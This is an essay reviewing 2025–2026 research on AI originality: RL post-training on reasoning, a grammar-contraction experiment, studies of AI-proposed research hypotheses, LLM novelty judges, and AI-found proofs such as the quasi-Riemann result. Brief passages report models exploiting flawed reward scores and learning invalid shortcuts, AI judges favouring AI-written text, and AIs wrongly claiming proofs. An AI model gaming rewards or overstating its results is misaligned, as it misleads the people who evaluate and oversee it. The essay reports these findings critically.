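*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the *ProRL* models with their starting model on 3,404 questions, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each. Four of the researchers had also worked on *ProRL*. A later *ProRL* model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. But chance alone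 should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were 3.6 times as many losses.

Much of the benefit was reliability. On a hard task about colouring networks, an earlier *ProRL* model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model. But with 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a clearer case of expansion. On one family of puzzles, the starting model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each, but after reinforcement learning in stages it solved the whole family. If the starting model had succeeded on even 0.1% of attempts, it should have solved about 12% of the problems.

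*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right about different phases of training. At first, training mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely, which narrows what the model does. Once those tokens have stabilised, longer training can start to favour tokens that were unlikely but useful. Wu and colleagues saw performance on two difficult tests improve and then worsen during one run, but that run had only 300 steps.

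### A grammar with known training data

When an ordinary language model produces a "new" method, nobody can be sure whether the method was already in its pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language.

The language has 20 letters, and its rules replace a letter with a string of two to six letters. An expansion applies a rule forwards and a contraction applies it backwards. Suppose the rules include a → bc, b → dff and c → ae. Then "dffae" contracts to "a" in three steps:

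$$\text{dffae} \to \text{bae} \to \text{bc} \to \text{a}$$

Pretraining used random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the second stage, the model received a long word that the researchers had built from one letter, and it had to contract the word back to that letter. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended with that letter, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps in between followed the rules.

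The model could write only 256 tokens. At level 1 the ordinary solution fits within this limit, and at each higher level it is one step further over. A model can therefore solve the higher levels only by finding a shorter way. The pretrained model rarely did:

| Level | Steps over the limit | Solved within 64 attempts (%) | Solved within 1,024 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
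| 2 | 1 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 11.25 | 17.5 |

Each level had 16 test problems, so the zeros at levels 4 and 5 represent 32,768 failed attempts. The average success rate there was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only levels 1 to 3.

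The model did so by building compressed procedures. One kind, which the researchers call a macro contraction, combines several successive steps into one, such as "bae" → "a". The other, a parallel contraction, does separate steps at the same time, such as "dffae" → "bc". Neither kind appeared in the pretraining data. For the first 5,000 rounds of training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single steps. Macros then became more common and overtook single steps at about round 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had found earlier in training.

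Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. With rejection fine-tuning on the same problems and with the same reward, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, because successful attempts also contain bad steps. An invalid shortcut sometimes leads to the right letter, and the model learns to imitate it along with the rest of the attempt.

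GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and some kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, training makes that step more likely if

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the result is $\tfrac12 - 1 = -\tfrac12$. GRPO discourages the shortcut, while rejection fine-tuning learns it from half of its examples. The model trained by imitation did explore, but many more of its shortcuts were invalid.

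Reinforcement learning assembled the compressed procedures, but it still depended heavily on pretraining to supply suitable parts. Models whose pretraining data rarely contained several contractions in a row never reliably developed the procedures. In one such model's data, contractions appeared about as often as in a more successful model's data, but less often one after another.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. The model again learned valid macros that nobody had demonstrated, and within 16 attempts it solved problems that its starting version rarely solved in 1,024. It also used one macro that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases. It never used a differently structured simplification, $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$, which would have helped in 11 cases.

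These results refute the claim that reinforcement learning can only make complete solutions more frequent. They don't establish how new the procedures are. Each one compresses steps the model already knew, and the model couldn't solve the harder problems before largely because of the length limit. In Boden's terms this is combination and exploration, though a mathematician who turns a long derivation into a reusable lemma does something similar.

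### How few decisions training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined the same question token by token in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but wherever its first choice of token differed from the trained model's, the software inserted the trained model's choice. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement.

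Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%, so the word evidently helps only in the right places.

A few inserted tokens can have a large effect, because each one influences everything after it. The mixed solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models both solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture solved 67.5%, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't treat these results as proof that training created new lines of reasoning.

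### Can training reinforce something the model never does?

There is a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't go beyond its starting model. The direction in which training moves the parameters is, on average,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)$$

where $y$ runs over all possible outputs and $R(y)$ is the reward. An output with a probability of zero never occurs, so it never earns a reward and adds nothing to the sum. Training can't reinforce it, however good it is.

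But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the softmax function gives every token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 250,624 has a chance of about one in $10^{5399}$ of writing any particular proof of 1,000 tokens. Every such proof is literally among the program's possible outputs already, but nobody would say that the program knows them. A claim about what a model "can already do" is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

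Some software sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero when it samples. Those probabilities may not stay at zero as the model trains. All outputs depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one solution changes the probabilities of others that the model has never tried. In the grammar experiment, a macro learned on an easy problem could also shorten the solution to a hard one that the model had never solved.

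The argument is stronger in practice. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 0.001 and eight attempts per problem, all eight fail more than 99% of the time.

In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues proposed a way for reinforcement learning to extend the range of problems a model can solve, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the ones a model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models,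 whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5. The result shows that a few examples can be enough to get the learning started, but because the teacher supplied some of the missing ideas, it is weak evidence on whether the models could have found them alone.

### Where evaluators are scarce

Both search and reinforcement learning depend on a test that is practical to run thousands or millions of times. Much of programming and mathematics has such tests. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that proving theorems was outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score a partly successful proof. Later systems handled proofs in other ways, and AI has since proved famous conjectures. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is its need for automatic evaluation, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand.

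Open-ended work often has no single right answer to check against. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give creative writing as an example in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. A model trained as a judge can score such work, but its scores only approximate what people want. Verma warns that a model in training can exploit errors in these scores and earn high marks for poor answers. A judge trained on people's past preferences may also undervalue a good but unfamiliar idea, which is the kind a search for novelty is supposed to find.

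Even a test that is exact and easy to run covers only what its designers thought to check. The grammar reward accepted solutions with invalid steps as long as the last letter was right, and many mathematics rewards likewise depend only on the final number. Actually testing a research proposal may take months of laboratory work, so people who want to know whether a model's proposals are good often have to rely on experts' opinions.

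## How original are the research ideas that language models propose?

Scientists who have just written a paper on a problem are well placed to judge other ideas about it. So Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed for the problems in the researchers' own papers. Their study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, is the largest of its kind so far.

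Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints, papers posted online without waiting for a journal. About 88% were in biology or medicine, and the rest were in chemistry or the social sciences. For each paper, a model summarized the puzzle and its background but left out the authors' answer. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the summary alone. The paper's authors received five of these, chosen to be clearly different, and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

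The researchers left out arXiv preprints because their full text is a standard part of language models' training data. This makes it less likely, though not impossible, that the models remembered the authors' answers.

The ratings averaged around the middle of the scale. They can't show whether AI ideas are more or less original than human ones, because the scientists rated only AI ideas and knew they came from AI. A hypothesis's novelty rating fell by about 0.3 points for every 0.1 increase in its similarity to the author's own. An author would naturally see a similar hypothesis as old, but it was new to a model that reached it from the summary alone. In Boden's terms, it was P-creative but not H-creative, so low novelty ratings may understate what the models can work out.

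Novelty also had little influence on which ideas the scientists wanted to pursue. Each extra point for probability was associated with a rise of 0.31 in willingness to pursue an idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. If scientists choose among AI suggestions this way, they may not pursue the most original ones.

The models' clearest weakness was that they almost never proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent (for example, that a popular drug does not slow a certain tumour). Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

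Scientists publish few negative findings, so a model that imitates their papers should propose few of them. These models proposed even fewer than the papers contain, which supports the sceptics. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the authors may have had early results suggesting no effect, which a model couldn't have learned from any summary.

### AI ideas before and after someone tries them

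In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared AI ideas directly with human ones. They recruited 49 experts in natural language processing to write one research idea each. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. A group of 79 experts, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed the human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. The researchers had a language model rewrite all the proposals in the same format to hide differences in style.

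The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5% of them. The model then compared the remaining proposals in pairs to find the best ones. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

This result depends partly on selection. The AI ideas were the top few out of about 200 different ones per topic, while each expert was paid $300 to come up with one idea in ten days. Some experts may have kept their best ideas for their own research. But people would use such a system the same way, by generating many ideas and picking the best, so the comparison is still informative.

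In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study, 19 human and 24 AI. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers then scored the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
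|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After people tried the ideas, the scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost the advantage they had on paper. In novelty, they went from 0.87 points ahead to 0.17 behind. In an analysis using one average score per idea, none of the final differences between the two groups was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse.

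The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Reviewers who had the full paper could compare its method with earlier work more closely. They may also have given disappointing projects lower scores on every measure. Reviewers rated the human and AI projects as almost equally faithful to the original ideas, so careless execution probably doesn't explain the difference.

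Both studies covered a single narrow field and used a model from 2024. They are stronger evidence about how to test research ideas than about what current models can do.

### How many of the ideas already existed?

A reviewer can call an idea novel because they don't know the paper it resembles. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' system, four of that team's published examples, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

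The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without crediting them. The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a 4 or 5, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of all documents). Only two documents got a 1.

One of the confirmed matches was a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is. It used the same method as a 2023 paper but called a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The proposal was one of the four published examples from Si and colleagues' 2024 study, and their reviewers hadn't noticed the match. Another of these examples received a confirmed score of 4. So some of the novelty that experts saw in the study was unfamiliar wording.

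The 24% is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Researchers also reinvent existing methods without knowing it, and Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask anyone to search human proposals in the same way. If 20% of human proposals had got a confirmed 4 or 5, the AI systems would be about as original as people, but if only 2% had, they would be far less original. The sample of 50 documents is also small. Even if it had been random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.

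The instructions may have pushed the experts towards finding matches. In four cases, researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the score by two points or more, although the 24% already reflects this. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

A close match also doesn't show that the model reproduced the earlier paper from its training data. The model may have produced the same method independently or taken it from the prompt, which in Si and colleagues' system includes the titles and abstracts of ten related papers.

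Software is not yet a good substitute for the experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 existing papers as new proposals. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet both a proposal and its source, the model recognised the copy 89% of the time. The hard part was finding the source, which the model did 51% of the time when it had to search a database of papers. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 proposals they gave it.

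### Do different models have the same ideas?

A thousand proposals could each pass a novelty check against the literature and still be variations on a handful of templates. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, points out that no score for a single idea can reveal this. Si and colleagues found that about 95% of one model's ideas were near-duplicates.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers, both within one model and across models. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers and measured their cosine similarity. In 79% of cases,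 a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Across different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word.

These figures look alarming next to the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only about 0.1. But that is a weak comparison, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue. Two descriptions of a phone case will be alike because they are both about phone cases. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also calls this comparison "only a reference".)

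To get a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

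When 43 of the original models wrote metaphors about time, 90% of their answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and people have been comparing it to a river since antiquity. To show that the models are more repetitive than people, someone would have to collect metaphors from people too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this in a small pilot but didn't use the results, because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

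Bao and colleagues compared research hypotheses from language models with those from human authors. Hypotheses from models without explicit reasoning were the most alike. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced a wider range of hypotheses, and that range did not differ significantly from the human one. This is good evidence that language models don't have to converge on similar ideas. But the study had only one set of human hypotheses per paper, so it can't show how much several human teams would have differed on the same puzzle. Similarity scores can also miss important differences, because two hypotheses may share most of their words but propose different mechanisms.

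It isn't clear whether the repetition comes from pretraining or from later training on people's preferences. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the cause, but they cite earlier studies that suggest several possible causes, including preference training, AI-generated training data and too little variety in the training text. Pretraining could also make different companies' models alike, because they train on much of the same text.

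In Bao and colleagues' results, base models didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses than models with further training, so preference training is unlikely to be the whole reason that nulls are missing. The wide range of the reasoning models suggests that later training doesn't always reduce variety. This evidence is indirect, and neither result settles the question for open-ended writing. A direct test would compare one model's responses to the same requests before and after preference training, at the same temperature, with those of a human group.

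Changing the prompt can make a model repeat the same idea less often. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors from "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery" and, in another version, told the model to avoid what most language models would write. Among answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers couldn't be classified. This partly agrees with *Creative Priming*, where adding text to the prompt also produced more unusual answers.

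### Can a language model judge novelty?

Developers often use language models to score the novelty of ideas that AI proposes, because expert reviews are slow and expensive. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from the Allen Institute for AI and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested how well this works. It used papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference that publishes its reviews. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its rating was in the top tenth for its area. Papers that met the opposite conditions counted as less novel.

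The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas from only the name of a research area. They assumed all of these ideas were less novel than the top human papers. To check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources, including 25 that the strongest AI judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time. This supports the assumption, but it isn't a fair test of AI originality, because the human ideas came from some of the best papers at the conference, while the model had a single attempt and no access to the literature.

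Six language models then judged single ideas or chose the more novel of two. In one prompt for pairs, the researchers told the model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to pick the novel one. When they removed the part about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with an AI idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, with ties counted as errors. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs.

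This instability doesn't depend on the labels being right. If a judge has accuracy $a$ with one prompt and $b$ with another on the same pairs, then

$$\text{share of verdicts that differ} \ge |a - b|$$

because the accuracy can change only where a verdict changes. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct, so at least one of the prompts must give many wrong answers.

No model was reliably steady. On pairs of human papers, the same change of prompt shifted Claude Opus 4.6's score by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. Testing on human papers alone would have made GPT-5.4 look like the more stable judge, but it was the one that failed on AI ideas. Some judges did well in particular settings. On single ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 out of 100 on a measure that balances accuracy on novel and less novel ideas, but the test was easy in that it left out ideas of intermediate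 novelty.

Giving the judges related papers helped less than one might expect. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Boden's combinational novelty always consists of existing ingredients, so the judge has to decide whether the combination is original. Two tools built to check novelty also did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt, by 8 to 29 points.

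Other studies found that AI judges score too generously and rarely use the ends of the scale. In *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), six models rated the novelty of 1,381 expert-written ideas on a scale of 1 to 5. They mostly gave 3s and 4s, and were off by about one point on average. Bao and colleagues compared the ratings of three AI judges with those of scientists, and no correlation was above 0.35. Two of the judges also rated human hypotheses, and both gave the AI hypotheses higher novelty scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36.

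The same preference appears with other kinds of text. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria report that AI judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel. Tutone and colleagues tested an AI judge on short stories, and it also gave the AI-written ones higher novelty scores, although people rated AI-written and human-written stories about equally and the judge had no information about who wrote them.

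An AI judge's novelty score is therefore poor evidence that a system has original ideas, or that one system is more original than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues had AI judges compare the ideas of stronger and weaker models, changing the prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points.

Training on expert ratings can improve a model's judgments of novelty. Bao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on their scientists' ratings, and in 69% of biology comparisons it correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel. In reviews from 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show that the model judges better than a reviewer. Bao and colleagues expect such a model to need recalibrating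 as a field's tastes change.

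## Do the mathematical proofs of 2026 contain new ideas?

Experts often disagree about whether a research idea is original, and it can take months to find out whether it works. In mathematics, a program can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. It is also usually easy to find out whether a theorem is new, because mathematicians keep track of the famous open problems. But deciding whether a correct proof contains a new idea takes people who understand it, and there may not yet be anyone who understands the most famous proof of 2026.

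### Six months of results

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture about points in the plane. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes it, as Zador explains in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. On 6 October, the company released hundreds of papers, which contained 377 results by Quanta Magazine's count in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the announcement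 came exactly six months after the first result.

Little is public about how the companies trained these models. OpenAI described the model behind the May result as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, according to Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, according to Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao calls the inner workings of such models "a corporate secret" in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't say how much of the ability came from predicting text and how much from reinforcement learning, with or without a proof checker. The proofs are evidence about what these methods can do together, not about self-supervised learning alone.

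### What the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, from the October release, is the best case to examine because it is a major result and experts have worked through the proof. Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula estimates how many there are up to any number $x$. The hypothesis concerns how far the true count can differ from this estimate.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this error to the zeta function,

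$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

The sum and the product are equal when the real part of the complex number $s$ is above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values of $s$. The values where it equals zero determine the error. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, the error is at most about $x^\theta$, ignoring smaller factors. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero that matters here has a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only requires that no zero has a real part above some fixed $\theta$ below 1. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this weaker hypothesis doesn't locate the zeros with real parts between 1/2 and $\theta$.

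Before the autumn of 2026, nobody had proved this for any $\theta$ below 1. OpenAI's model proved it for 7/8, for the zeta function and some related families of functions. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) lists these families. There are about $5 \times 10^{77}$ primes below $10^{80}$. The estimate of this number would be off by at most about $10^{40}$ with $\theta = 1/2$, and by at most about $10^{70}$ with $\theta = 7/8$. The second guarantee is far weaker, but Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker hypothesis.

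A textbook identity shows how someone might prove such a thing. Let $\mu(n)$ be 0 if a square larger than 1 divides $n$, and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$, depending on whether $n$ has an even or odd number of prime factors. Then

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mu(n)}{n^s}$$

Suppose the pluses and minuses cancel so well that the sum of $\mu(n)$ up to $X$ never exceeds a constant times $X^\theta$. The right-hand side is then finite whenever the real part of $s$ is above $\theta$, so $\zeta(s)$ can't be zero there. We can therefore rule out zeros in that region by proving that the cancellation happens, but this is difficult.

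A later proof, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), ends with a similar step. It shows that a certain weighted sum grows no faster than about $X^{599/600}$, which implies that there are no zeros with a real part above 599/600. A person supplied the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the person then improved it.

### Old parts, new connection

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts, but revealed hidden connections between old ones. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the proof draws on techniques that Dunn and other mathematicians developed.

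Sceptics can fairly point out that the ingredients were in the literature, and so probably in the training data. The way they were combined was new, or somebody would already have proved the theorem. In Boden's terms this is combinational novelty, and it meets her definition of a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable.

Williams reports that Tao said in March 2026 that proving the full Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas of mathematics". Tao evidently thought a new connection would be an advance that made solving a great problem impressive. The quasi-Riemann proof at least comes close to making such a connection.

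Other people quickly put the ideas to use. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the exact formulas of OpenAI's proof, varies its parameters and gets bounds better than 7/8. By 12 October, Thorner had a version for every number field, in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (2026). (A number field is a system of numbers that extends the fractions, for instance by adding $\sqrt{2}$.) Thorner followed the strategy of recent work on a different problem, Artin's primitive root conjecture, and says that the hardest additional part was formalising an existing theory by Kazhdan and Patterson. The two papers show that the methods work beyond the one theorem, but their speed doesn't show that people found the ideas easy to absorb, because both relied on AI tools.

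### The mathematician who saw "original ingenious ideas"

Expert opinion on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture is much better documented. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős's best construction was a square grid. Since $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, a point inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. Shrinking the grid by that factor turns all of these into unit distances. By choosing better numbers than 65, Erdős got $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ pairs at unit distance, where $c$ is a positive constant. The $c/\log\log n$ term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is unavoidable. OpenAI's model found sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs for a fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and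 colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. The conjecture is false because $\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

The points of Erdős's grid are the complex numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Each takes two coordinates to describe, so mathematicians say the system has degree 2. Erdős kept this system and used more and more primes to build the distance. The model did roughly the reverse, keeping the set of primes fixed and using systems of higher and higher degree.

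Most parts of the proof were already known. Alon and colleagues trace the towers of number fields to a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich, and the counting argument to ideas that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had recorded. They identify letting the degree grow as new. They also found that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published a stronger result on splitting primes than the one the model derived, and that using it makes the proof simpler. The model's use of the weaker result is some evidence that it was not just copying a published argument, since a copy would more likely have included the stronger one.

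The nine mathematicians also added individual comments to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and they disagree about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto, the most enthusiastic, calls the proof very "human" and concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Switching from varying the primes to varying the field is familiar in some parts of number theory, but using a tower of fields in this kind of problem is much less common.

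Will Sawin explains why people could easily miss the idea of using a sequence of number systems. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives exactly the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters or that a sequence is worth trying. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and had thought of increasing the system's degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

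Thomas Bloom was surprised by the result, but less so after learning that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of the old construction. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, since most experts thought the conjecture was true. According to Physics World, OpenAI denied rehashing prior work and said that the model brought ideas from algebraic number theory to a geometric question, which also fits a combination of existing ideas.

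Human mathematicians also recombine existing ideas. Wood writes that applying ideas from one field to another frequently leads to interesting and powerful things. Daniel Litt compares the disproof to two admired human proofs, Dvir's of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's of the sensitivity conjecture, each of which settled a well-known problem with a fairly short, clever argument. But Litt thinks such cases are relatively rare, and that famous problems in algebraic geometry more often need new theory. So recombination is a respectable way to prove theorems, but these comments don't establish that most human proofs are only recombination.

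### Counting the hints

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, suggests a way to put proofs on a common scale. Imagine giving an expert just enough hints to reconstruct the proof. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly the smallest possible value of

$$2^k + t$$

The $2^k$ is there because an expert without the hints could try every sequence of $k$ bits. Naming three techniques out of 1,000, for example, takes about 27 bits, because there are about 166 million ways to choose them. By this measure, a proof that uses only familiar techniques can still be very hard to find. Gowers admits that the measure needs refining, because a short hint can be extremely surprising.

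For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks the hints would be few and mostly generic. One is to look for a counterexample. This hint contains only one bit of information, but it would have helped a lot, since Gowers had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Another is to generalise the standard construction. A third, which Sawin suggested, is to use number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers contrasts this with a human proof by Guth and Katz on a closely related problem, about how many different distances $n$ points must determine. He guesses that their proof would need a longer sequence of hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

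Gowers would still have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He also bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they looked. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a good candidate, although nobody seems to have worked out its hints.

None of this shows how often the models fail. Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, only some of which it solved. Wood adds that the published proof leaves out all the times an AI wrongly claimed to have a proof. Failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct, but a high failure rate would mean that these models depend heavily on someone or something to pick out the good attempts.

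### A proof that nobody has digested

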